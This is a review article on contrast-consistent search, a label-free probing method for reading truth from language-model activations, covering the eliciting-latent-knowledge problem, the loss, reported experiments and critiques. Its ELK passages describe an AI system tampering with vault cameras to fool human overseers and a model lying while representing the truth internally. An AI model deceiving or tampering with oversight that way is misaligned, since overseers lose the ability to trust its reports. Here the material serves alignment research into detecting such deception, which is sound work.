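# Replications and critiques of contrast-consistent search, a label-free method for finding truth in language models

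## The latent-knowledge problem and the claims made for contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for answering yes-no questions from the internal states of a language model, without using labelled examples or the model's own answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the method and was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. A researcher writes each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, and trains a small classifier to give the two versions confident and opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues argued that truth behaves this way inside a model and that little else does. Other researchers have since reproduced much of the accuracy on the original datasets but disputed the explanation. In their experiments, the classifier often follows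 whatever property of the text is most prominent, and its answers change with the wording of the prompt.

CCS addresses a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to find out what knowledge a model contains when nobody can check its answers.

### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. The model uses the final vector to predict the next token. The vectors along the way are called activations, or hidden states, and there is one for every token at every layer (*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, 2025). Nobody chooses what the activations contain, because designers specify how a model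 learns, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text. To build one, a researcher runs texts through the model, saves the activation vector at a chosen token and layer for each text, and fits the classifier to the saved vectors. The model stays frozen, so probes take little enough compute to try at many layers, an advantage that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction a vector lies. Researchers use "truth direction" to mean a direction along which true and false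 statements separate.

In ordinary, supervised probing, the researcher has a label for every text and adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers interested in linguistics used such probes to catalogue what models represent, from parts of speech to sentence length.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why a probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret. A flexible probe can memorise its training data. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the real labels with random ones, which a probe can only memorise, the accuracy of non-linear probes tended to fall only slightly, while that of linear probes fell much more. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property never varied, which made it useless for the model's task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict that property from the activations.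 A successful probe therefore shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A label-free probe has the same form as a supervised probe and takes the same activations as input, but it is trained without right answers. Instead, its outputs must meet a condition. For CCS, the condition applies to contrast pairs, which are two versions of a question with opposite answers appended. Without labels, human mistakes cannot enter through them. But the training also doesn't specify truth, so any other property that meets the condition is an equally good solution.

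### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the underlying problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI system guards a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate well.

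Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look fine, but a model that predicts it correctly must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering is why the footage looks as it does. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the model represents but its output does not reveal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it.

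The natural first attempt is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", which uses the same internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can reliably label only the situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables onto human concepts and reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that belief as its answer. Where people judge correctly, the two reporters agree and score equally in training. Where the people who write the labels are wrong, training rewards the human simulator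 for reproducing their mistake and penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

Better labels do not remove the difficulty. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Training on these labels would penalise a reporter that copies the watchers, but not one that draws the best inferences possible within human concepts. The second kind of reporter would still fail once the AI system exploited a physical effect that no person understands. AI assistance could help labellers understand more, but ARC thought a model might still learn things in training that people could not learn, even with help. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

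The report is set up as a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a single plausible case that defeats it. Two of the defeated strategies bear directly on CCS. One is to penalise complicated reporters, because looking up an answer in the predictor should be simpler than simulating a person. This works if the predictor represents the answer simply, but fails if its concepts differ so much from human ones that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person.

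The other strategy is to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues objected that a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks, which they called playing the "look consistent game". They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They said this argument was far from conclusive, and left open the possibility that some consistency check would make honest answers require much less computation than dishonest ones.

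They did not formally define what a model "knows". One sign they listed is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks a fact in the world and lowers the model's loss because it does so. Probing alone cannot meet this standard. A probe can find a feature that tracks the fact, but its accuracy doesn't show whether that tracking lowers the loss.

### Why a label-free method looked attractive

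Burns and colleagues took up a similar problem. ARC wanted a strategy that would work however a model reasoned internally, whereas Burns and colleagues wanted one that worked on the models of 2022 and might keep working on later ones. Burns explained the reasoning in a forum post the same month, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022).

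He asks the reader to imagine GPT-n, a distant successor to OpenAI's GPT-3, which has learned to predict news articles from their publication dates so well that it can predict future news. Such a model would in some sense understand the world better than people do, but nobody would know how to read out its beliefs. If its developers trained it on human feedback, they would have two poor options. They could restrict it to claims that people can assess, which would waste much of what it knows, or let it make other claims and risk rewarding false ones that evaluators mistake for true.

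Methods for making models truthful are also hard to evaluate on GPT-3. It is at most about as capable as a person, so human feedback more or less suffices, and a method that works on it may depend on supervision that people won't be able to give more capable models. A label-free method doesn't use that supervision, so it should make no special difference to the method whether people can answer a question, and success on questions they can answer is at least some evidence about those they can't. The same reasoning led Burns to exclude the model's own outputs. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, so using its outputs would reintroduce human judgement.

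Burns gave three intuitions for why truth might be found in unlabelled activations. First, models learn features that help with prediction, and representing whether a passage is true should help because true text tends to be followed by more true text. Second, features often correspond to directions in activation space, so a simple probe may detect them. Third, truth obeys logic, so if a statement is true, its negation is false. A search for a feature with that property might find truth without labelled examples.

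Burns described two ways this could fail. A powerful model might have superhuman knowledge that it never connects to sentences, just as MuZero, a game-playing system, has concepts with no link to language. The model would probably also represent what a person would say, which follows the same logical rules, and the search might find that feature instead. This second problem is the human simulator again, now as a direction in the activations rather than a trained reporter. Burns guessed that the language models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" but no judgment of their own. If so, experiments on them could not show that a method finds the model's judgment rather than the human one.

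He hypothesized that there would be few candidates because a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. For a typical question, it may be useful for the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would believe it. It is seldom useful to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it, unless the prompt is about his beliefs. He suggested that researchers could list the candidates by running a search like CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a feature uncorrelated with those already found. One of the candidates would be the model's actual belief.

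Picking it out would then take very little information, since one bit is enough to choose between two candidates and three bits to choose among eight. Burns imagined that one to three bits would still be needed at this stage, and he thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference. He hoped to supply these last bits without labels as well. If the two candidates were human opinion and the model's belief, they could be told apart on questions too hard for any person, where the feature for human opinion should be near fifty-fifty while the feature for the model's belief stays confident. He credited this idea to Beth Barnes. For a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say, he had only a rougher sketch, which relies on the simulated liar having to keep track of its lies.

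All of this depends on the number of such features being small. Burns supported that with an argument about usefulness but did not measure the number. His argument also covers only features that resemble truth. A search for consistency will accept any feature that gives opposite values to the two halves of a contrast pair, even one unrelated to truth, and there could be many more of those.

### The five claims

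The paper and the post together make several claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. For example, a probe could answer questions accurately for reasons unrelated to logical consistency. Later sections refer to the claims by the numbers below.

1. A probe trained on activations without labels answers yes-no questions accurately, and on average more accurately than the model's own output does when someone asks it directly (zero-shot accuracy). This claim comes from the paper, although its authors add that beating zero-shot accuracy was not their main goal. In the post Burns is more struck by the fact that the method works at all, since it had not been clear to him beforehand that anyone could do better than chance from unlabelled activations.

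2. The probe's accuracy depends less on the prompt than zero-shot accuracy does, and it survives prompts that mislead the model. This too comes from the paper. To mislead a model, Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to imitate the errors while still "knowing" better. In a footnote they concede that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy merely because it was unfamiliar.

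3. A single direction works across tasks: a probe trained on one dataset also works on others, including datasets with different kinds of question and different answer words. The claim comes from the paper, where a section heading states it flatly. The text below the heading is more careful, and concludes that models "may" have a representation of truth that is independent of the task and that CCS "may" approximately find it.

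4. Consistency is what picks truth out, because few other features have it. Both sources contain this claim. In the paper it is the premise from which the authors derive the method, and they argue for it by intuition. The post builds on it with the hypothesis that a model holds only a few truth-like features.

5. What the probe finds is the model's own knowledge, distinct from what the model says. The paper makes this claim in a limited sense, as a contrast with the model's outputs: its authors argue that CCS does more than recover answers that the outputs already contain. The stronger sense, in which the probe finds what the model believes and not what a person would say, appears in the post only as a hope for a later version of the method. Burns states there that the paper does not show that anyone can separate the two. Nor, he writes, does it show that existing models have beliefs in a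 very meaningful sense, that the method can recover superhuman knowledge, or that it can catch a model that is actively deceptive. Later authors have mostly cited the limited sense. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still explains ELK through the direct translator and the human simulator, lists the CCS paper among the evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

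## How the method works and what its authors reported

CCS relies on the idea that truth is consistent, so it needs no labeled answers. For each question, the probe assigns a probability to each of two opposite answers. One probability should be high and the other low, and CCS searches for probe weights that produce this pattern across a set of questions.

### Contrast pairs and activations

Burns and colleagues turn each example in a dataset into a contrast pair, which is two copies of a question with different answers. For example, they might take the film review "I loved this movie" and ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative. One copy, $x^+$, ends with the answer "positive", and the other, $x^-$, ends with "negative". Exactly one answer is right, and the method is trained without labels showing which.

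Tasks with more than two possible answers must first be reduced to two. DBpedia, for example, sorts encyclopedia texts into 14 classes. Burns and colleagues paired the right class with a randomly chosen wrong one, listed the two in random order as "choice 1" and "choice 2", and appended "choice 1" to one copy of the prompt and "choice 2" to the other. This step uses the labels to identify the right class, but the probe never receives them.

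For each copy, CCS uses the last token's activation vector at one chosen layer, written $\phi(x)$. The last token is part of the answer, so its activations can reflect both the question and the answer.

Models such as T5 have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output, so a researcher has to choose which to probe. To probe the encoder, Burns and colleagues gave it the question together with a candidate answer and left the decoder's input empty. If the encoder had received only the question, its activations would have been identical for both candidate answers, and the probe could have learned nothing from them.

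### Normalisation

The activations of the two copies differ for two reasons. One copy is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, and a probe that simply detected the last word would always give opposite values. To remove this shortcut, Burns and colleagues computed the mean activation of all the $x^+$ copies, $\mu^+$, and of all the $x^-$ copies, $\mu^-$, and subtracted each mean from its own group:

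$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Both groups now have a mean of zero. A linear probe therefore gives them the same average score, so it cannot score every "positive" copy high and every "negative" copy low.

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the vectors by their average length, which they considered less essential. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of faults in the team's released code, the GitHub version left out this scaling by default, which makes a large difference if the training includes even a slight penalty on large weights. The code also normalised the data before separating training questions from test questions. This leaks no labels, but the test questions influence the means, so the test data are not wholly unseen.

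### The loss

The probe is linear, with weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$, and it passes its score through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities that the probe gives to the two halves of a pair. The CCS loss for that pair is the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term:

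$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Training minimises the average of this sum over all pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it has a trivial solution, since a probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent. The confidence term penalises that solution by requiring the smaller of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Some examples:

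| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row gives the lowest loss a probe can reach if it assigns the same value to every text, 0.2, which makes it a natural point of comparison. The last two rows show that the loss is the same whether a probe gives 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones or the reverse.

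Away from these extremes, the original confidence term can give a probe and its reverse slightly different losses. Reversing the probe in the first row turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, although both probes separate the pair equally well. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) used a symmetric version from 2023 that also counts the distance from 1, which gives both probes a loss of 0.02.

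Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with each term alone, on activations from Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta. They used five datasets on which CCS works well, with accuracies from 87% to 100%. With only the confidence term, accuracy was between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and it stayed low when they ruled out the trivial solution by other means. The confidence term must therefore do more than prevent that solution, and they found that it pushes the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. This is a problem for claim 4, because the term that expresses the logic of negation contributes less to accuracy than the term intended as a safeguard.

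Robert Huben, who reviewed the paper on his blog in December 2022, described how the activations could still reveal the answer word after normalisation. Suppose a feature is +1 when the text ends in "yes" and −1 when it ends in "no", but has the wrong sign in 1% of cases. The mean for the "yes" group is then 0.98. Subtracting it leaves +0.02 for most of that group and −1.98 for the exceptions, while the "no" group has the same values with opposite signs. The sign of the feature still identifies the last word 99% of the time.

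A probe with large enough weights could turn those small remainders into confident answers. If the errors in the two groups are independent, about 98% of pairs would get opposite values and the average loss would be about 0.03, far below the 0.2 of a constant guess. Such a probe would meet the training condition very well without containing any information about truth. Huben suggested that a non-linear probe might reduce the errors further by combining several such features. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and didn't seem to find such odd features, which satisfied Huben.

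### Training and the choice of sign

Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times, each time from different random weights and for 1,000 passes over the data, and kept the version with the lowest loss. This selection needs no labels because the loss doesn't depend on them.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93% with almost no variation between runs. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. When runs vary this much, keeping the one with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy.

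To answer a question, CCS averages the evidence from the two halves:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

With the values 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85. The probe puts the pair on the $x^+$ side, but the loss does not determine whether that side means "true" or "false", so someone still has to choose the sign.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high probe output meant "true" or "false". They computed the accuracy on a test set under both interpretations and reported the higher one. In an appendix, they suggested a way to decide without labels, by checking how the probe classifies compound statements, but they did not use it in the experiments.

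The sign is only one bit of information per test set, but choosing it this way means that CCS can never score below 50%. On 400 test questions, random guessing would score about 52% on average under this rule. Neither the zero-shot baseline nor the supervised probe had the same advantage. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still follows this practice when reporting CCS as a baseline, and also takes the best accuracy across layers. Both choices require labels, so its CCS figure is an upper estimate of what someone without labels would get.

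### Accuracy compared with asking the model

Burns and colleagues tested six models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill gaps in text, GPT-J continues a text from left to right, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. The ten datasets include film and product reviews, news topics, yes-no questions about a passage, everyday cause and effect, and the endings of short stories. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They put each example into 5 to 13 prompt templates, depending on the dataset, with an average of about nine.

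They compared CCS with two other methods. In calibrated zero-shot prompting, they asked the model directly and compared the probabilities of the two answers, setting the cut-off so that half of the predictions went each way. The other method was a supervised probe, a logistic regression trained on the same activations with the correct labels. It serves as a ceiling on how much a linear probe can extract.

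| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

In the main result, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of these averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which makes its direct answers unusually good. That is a sensible reason, but including T0 would narrow the gap from 4 points to 1.2, with averages of 72.3% for CCS and 71.1% for zero-shot prompting.

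The gain is also uneven. T5 improves by almost 13 points, more than the other four models together, while RoBERTa gets slightly worse. Without T5, the average gain would be a little under 2 points, so its size depends heavily on which models are included. T5 does poorly when prompted directly, with a zero-shot accuracy of only 58.8%, but its activations contain enough information for a supervised probe to reach 84.6%, which fits the idea of latent knowledge.

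Sampling error does not explain the difference. The tests used 3,800 different questions, and the authors estimated that the standard error of an average was at most about 0.8 points. That estimate accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of models or datasets.

Huben thought the score was too low to rely on, since it leaves an error rate of 29%, though he added that this was only a first version of the method. He also questioned the zero-shot baseline of 67%, because language models respond strongly to instructions and accuracy might have been higher if the prompt had told the model that it was an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. He suggested testing both methods with such a prompt.

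The first half of claim 2, that CCS halves prompt sensitivity, is based on how much accuracy varies between templates. The standard deviation averaged 6.1 points for zero-shot prompting and 3.2 for CCS. Training may explain part of this difference, because each CCS probe learned from all of a dataset's templates together, whereas zero-shot prompting was not fitted to them. On T0, accuracy varied less for zero-shot prompting (2.7 points) than for CCS (3.3).

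CCS could also work with very little data. Burns and colleagues trained probes on small samples and found that even a single contrast pair sometimes gave good accuracy, though results varied widely between datasets. For this experiment they trained on the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, so labels helped choose the training data. They took the result as a sign that the direction is easy to find, and drew the same conclusion when simpler methods, such as PCA on differences, came close to CCS.

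### Transfer between datasets

A probe trained on one dataset might have learned something peculiar to it, such as a tendency for "yes" to be the right answer. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. For example, they tested a probe trained on reviews, with the answers "positive" and "negative", on questions about a text, with the answers "yes" and "no".

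On most datasets, probes transferred from another dataset did about as well as probes trained on the dataset itself. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points higher than the average without transfer. The authors guessed that right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in the activations on an easy task like this one, which would make the direction easier to learn. Probes trained on film reviews and probes trained on encyclopedia topics also had similar accuracy, though the tasks have little in common.

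These results are good evidence that the probes do not depend on a particular pair of answer words. They are weaker evidence for claim 3, that a single direction works across tasks, because Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for every dataset. The position of the boundary therefore adapted to the test data, even though the weights stayed the same. The sign rule also refers to the labelling of "a given test set". If they applied it separately to each transfer test, a probe that swapped true and false on the new dataset would have counted as a success. Someone using the probe on questions with unknown answers could not detect this reversal.

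### The misleading prefix

If CCS finds knowledge represented inside a model, and not merely the answers the model outputs, its accuracy should hold up when those answers get worse. The prefix was meant to make them worse by showing the model questions with absurd answers, such as that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

The results on UnifiedQA seem to strongly support the second half of claim 2. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Among the other five models, the largest fall in zero-shot accuracy was on T5, from 58.8% to 56.0%, and zero-shot accuracy rose on RoBERTa and GPT-J. On DeBERTa, CCS accuracy fell by about 3 points and zero-shot accuracy by less than 1.

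Huben considered this the weak point of the robustness claim. He wrote that the result could mean that CCS avoids a rare failure, or that the test provides little evidence about robustness because the prefix did not disturb five of the six models.

It is also doubtful that the prefix misled UnifiedQA in the intended sense, since correct answers had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues looked for further evidence in the model's most probable next words. On film reviews without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, words irrelevant to the question became more probable than either. These included many numbers, perhaps because several of the absurd answers contain numbers.

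The authors saw this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers, but it fits confusion at least as well. A model that had learned from the prefix to answer falsely should call good films bad, which would push its accuracy below 50%, yet UnifiedQA still answered about 71% of the questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can remain accurate while unusual text disrupts a model's output, but it does not test a model that represents the right answer internally and gives a wrong one.

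CCS's robustness to the prefix also depends on which activations it uses. The stable result for UnifiedQA came from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder, whose activations lead directly to the output, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it lowered zero-shot accuracy. They concluded that earlier parts of a model are less tied to its output and that CCS can take advantage of this. Consistent with that conclusion, CCS did better on T5 and UnifiedQA with middle layers than with the last ones. The decoder result also means that the CCS loss does not by itself make a probe robust.

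Burns and colleagues also tested CCS in a set-up designed to remove useful output from the model. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill gaps in text, and gave it Amazon reviews with no gaps. They also put the word "positive" or "negative" in a sentence before the review, so that the last token came long after the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, about the same as in the ordinary set-up, while a version of zero-shot prompting adapted to this test reached 71.6%.

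This is the paper's clearest support for claim 5 in its limited sense, because the probe extracted far more than the researchers could get from the model's output. But the low zero-shot score does not mean that the model was generating false statements, because the researchers had not asked it a question in a form it could answer.

### What the experiments left open

The paper measures accuracy against the datasets' labels, which human annotators or reviewers supplied. Huben objected that this measures latent knowledge only if one assumes that the model's knowledge matches the labels exactly. A probe could score well on questions about reviews and still fail on a question like whether the model plans to harm people. He accepted that there was no direct way to measure latent knowledge, since the research aims to find one.

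Huben also doubted Burns's expectation that a model would represent only a few truth-like features. He argued that GPT models are good at playing roles, so they might represent what is true according to hundreds of different viewpoints. These viewpoints would disagree in complicated ways, and most of them might be wrong. CCS could find any of them, and people using it would struggle to tell which one was the model's own. He accepted that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but he wanted experimental evidence.

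Burns and colleagues wrote that CCS requires a direction that separates true inputs from false ones well enough for a supervised probe to succeed. For such a direction to exist, the model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and must do so while processing the text. They did not know when these conditions hold. They also listed cases the method does not cover, such as questions without a yes-no form and answers that are not clearly right or wrong.

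They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up. They gave the example of agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by deceiving each other. Such an agent might lie convincingly while still representing internally that it was lying. CCS might detect the contradiction, but they thought it could need changes to make sure it recovered the truth rather than what the model says.

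In his companion post, Burns added that CCS still occasionally performed no better than chance. He wrote that it also seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, and that the team did not understand why and had not tried hard to fix the problem. GPT-J is the only one of the six models that is purely autoregressive, as most later large language models are, and CCS had its lowest average accuracy on it. A bug in the code may have contributed. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, one version of the code wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker to GPT-J's inputs. Since CCS reads the activations at the last token, it would have read those at the marker instead of those at the answer. The list does not report GPT-J's accuracy with the bug fixed.

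## Why the consistency loss does not single out truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved that every yes-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. This counts against Claim 4, that consistency picks out truth because few other features are consistent. They stated the result as two theorems and proved each in a few lines of algebra.

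### Every yes-no property can reach zero loss

Theorem 1 concerns an arbitrary property $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. It could be whether the right answer is "yes", whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a separate coin toss for each question. Consider a probe that outputs $h(q)$ on the half of the contrast pair ending in "yes" and the opposite on the half ending in "no":

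$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is then

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h(q) - \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\right]^2 = \left[h(q) - h(q)\right]^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is the square of the smaller output. Since $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two outputs is always 0, so this term is zero as well. The probe's answer to the question is the average

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q) + \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\right] = h(q)$$

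The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are simply the values of $h$.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question begins with the letter W and 0 otherwise:

| Question | Right answer | $h$ | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Was Mozart a painter? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
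| Will ice float on water? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe has zero loss on all four questions but gets only two of them right. Reversing its sign doesn't help, because the probe then gets only the other two right.

The loss does not detect the problem because it compares only the two halves of each pair, not one question with another. All sixteen ways to answer four yes-no questions have zero loss. For a thousand questions there are $2^{1000}$ ways, so the loss by itself leaves one bit undecided for every question, as much information as a full set of labels would provide. Burns had hoped that only one to three bits would remain, but he was counting just the truth-like features that a model represents, whereas Theorem 1 covers every conceivable property.

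The W probe reverses $h$ when the text ends in "no", so its output depends on the answer word as well as the question. A truth probe's output must also reverse with the answer word, because "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true and "Are cats mammals? No" is false. This dependence is therefore not a reason to exclude the W probe.

### Every probe has an equally good rival

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. Theorem 2 therefore covers probes with outputs in between. By this theorem, for any probe $p$ and any assignment $g$ of "yes" or "no" to the questions, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss as $p$ and gives the answers in $g$.

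Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a corrected version of the loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which biases the probe downward. To see the bias, suppose that a probe has to give the same value $k$ to every text. Its loss is

$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2$$

which is lowest at $k = 0.4$. The natural way to express ignorance would be 0.5, but that scores worse. The symmetrised loss removes the bias by also counting the distance from 1:

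$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-)^2$$

| Constant output | Original loss | Symmetrised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A constant 0.5 is still not the best answer, but 0.4 and 0.6 now score the same.

The rival probe keeps both of $p$'s outputs on each question where $p$'s answer matches the one in $g$, and replaces each output with 1 minus itself where the answers differ. For example, if $p$ gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two halves of a pair, its answer is "yes", because the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85. If $g$ assigns "no" to that question, the new outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, so the average becomes 0.15 and the answer becomes "no".

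The loss stays the same for any such pair. The consistency term is the square of $p^+ + p^- - 1$, and replacing both outputs changes only the sign of that sum, from 0.1 to −0.1 in the example. The symmetrised confidence term depends on the smallest of four numbers, and the replacement only reorders them. In the example they are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the total loss is 0.02 both before and after the replacement. The average, however, changes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, which reverses the answer unless the average is exactly 0.5.

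In the paper's notation, the rival probe is $p' = p \oplus (f_p \oplus g)$, where $f_p$ is the original probe's answer and $a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$. The operation $\oplus$ leaves $a$ unchanged when $b$ is 0 and turns it into $1 - a$ when $b$ is 1.

The result does not depend much on the correction. With the original loss, the two probes can differ slightly, but not on any pair whose outputs add to exactly 1. Theorem 1 holds for both versions of the loss.

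### What the theorems leave open

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show that these probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations or that training would find them. For instance, the activation of the last token may contain little information about the first letter of a question. Which of the many zero-loss solutions CCS finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning everything other than the loss that affects the outcome, including the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the training algorithm.

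A defender of CCS could accept both theorems and still argue that these biases favour truth. Besides relying on the loss, Burns and colleagues assumed that models represent truth along a direction and represent few similar features. But on this argument, when CCS works, it does so because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, not because of logic. Only experiments can show how often truth is prominent enough.

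Farquhar and colleagues argue that nobody has a sound reason to expect the biases to favour knowledge. The most prominent feature could be knowledge, but it could equally be the answer word, which normalisation only partly removes, or something else. On this view, whoever claims that a CCS probe has found knowledge must prove it. Critics don't have to show in each case that the probe has found something else, although the same paper does show this in experiments with deliberately planted distractors.

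They also reject Burns's fallback of listing the few truth-like features and picking out the one that tracks the model's own beliefs. They argue that language models can represent a great many features, and that those tracking other people's beliefs should be useful for predicting text from the internet. Their examples are political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Like Huben's objection about role-playing, this argument is about what would be useful to a model, and neither side has counted the features.

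A linear probe can also fit an irrelevant property by accident. If the activation vectors have more dimensions than there are training texts, the probe can usually assign almost any combination of "yes" and "no" answers to the training pairs at very low loss, even after normalisation. Low training loss is then very weak evidence that the probe has found a real regularity, and only the loss on new questions can show whether it has.

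### A precedent in image models

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to one about disentangled representations. Researchers in that field want a model to describe an image using separate numbers for separate facts, such as an object's position and its size, and hoped models could learn to do this without labels.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot determine the right description. In a simple case, two independent quantities, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both follow a standard bell curve. The mixtures $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same curve. A generator that uses the mixtures can produce exactly the same images as one that uses the original quantities, so a method that uses only the images cannot determine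 which pair is the real one. If it recovers one pair, each of its outputs mixes the two quantities in the other. The theorem also covers any larger number of independent quantities, and distributions other than the bell curve.

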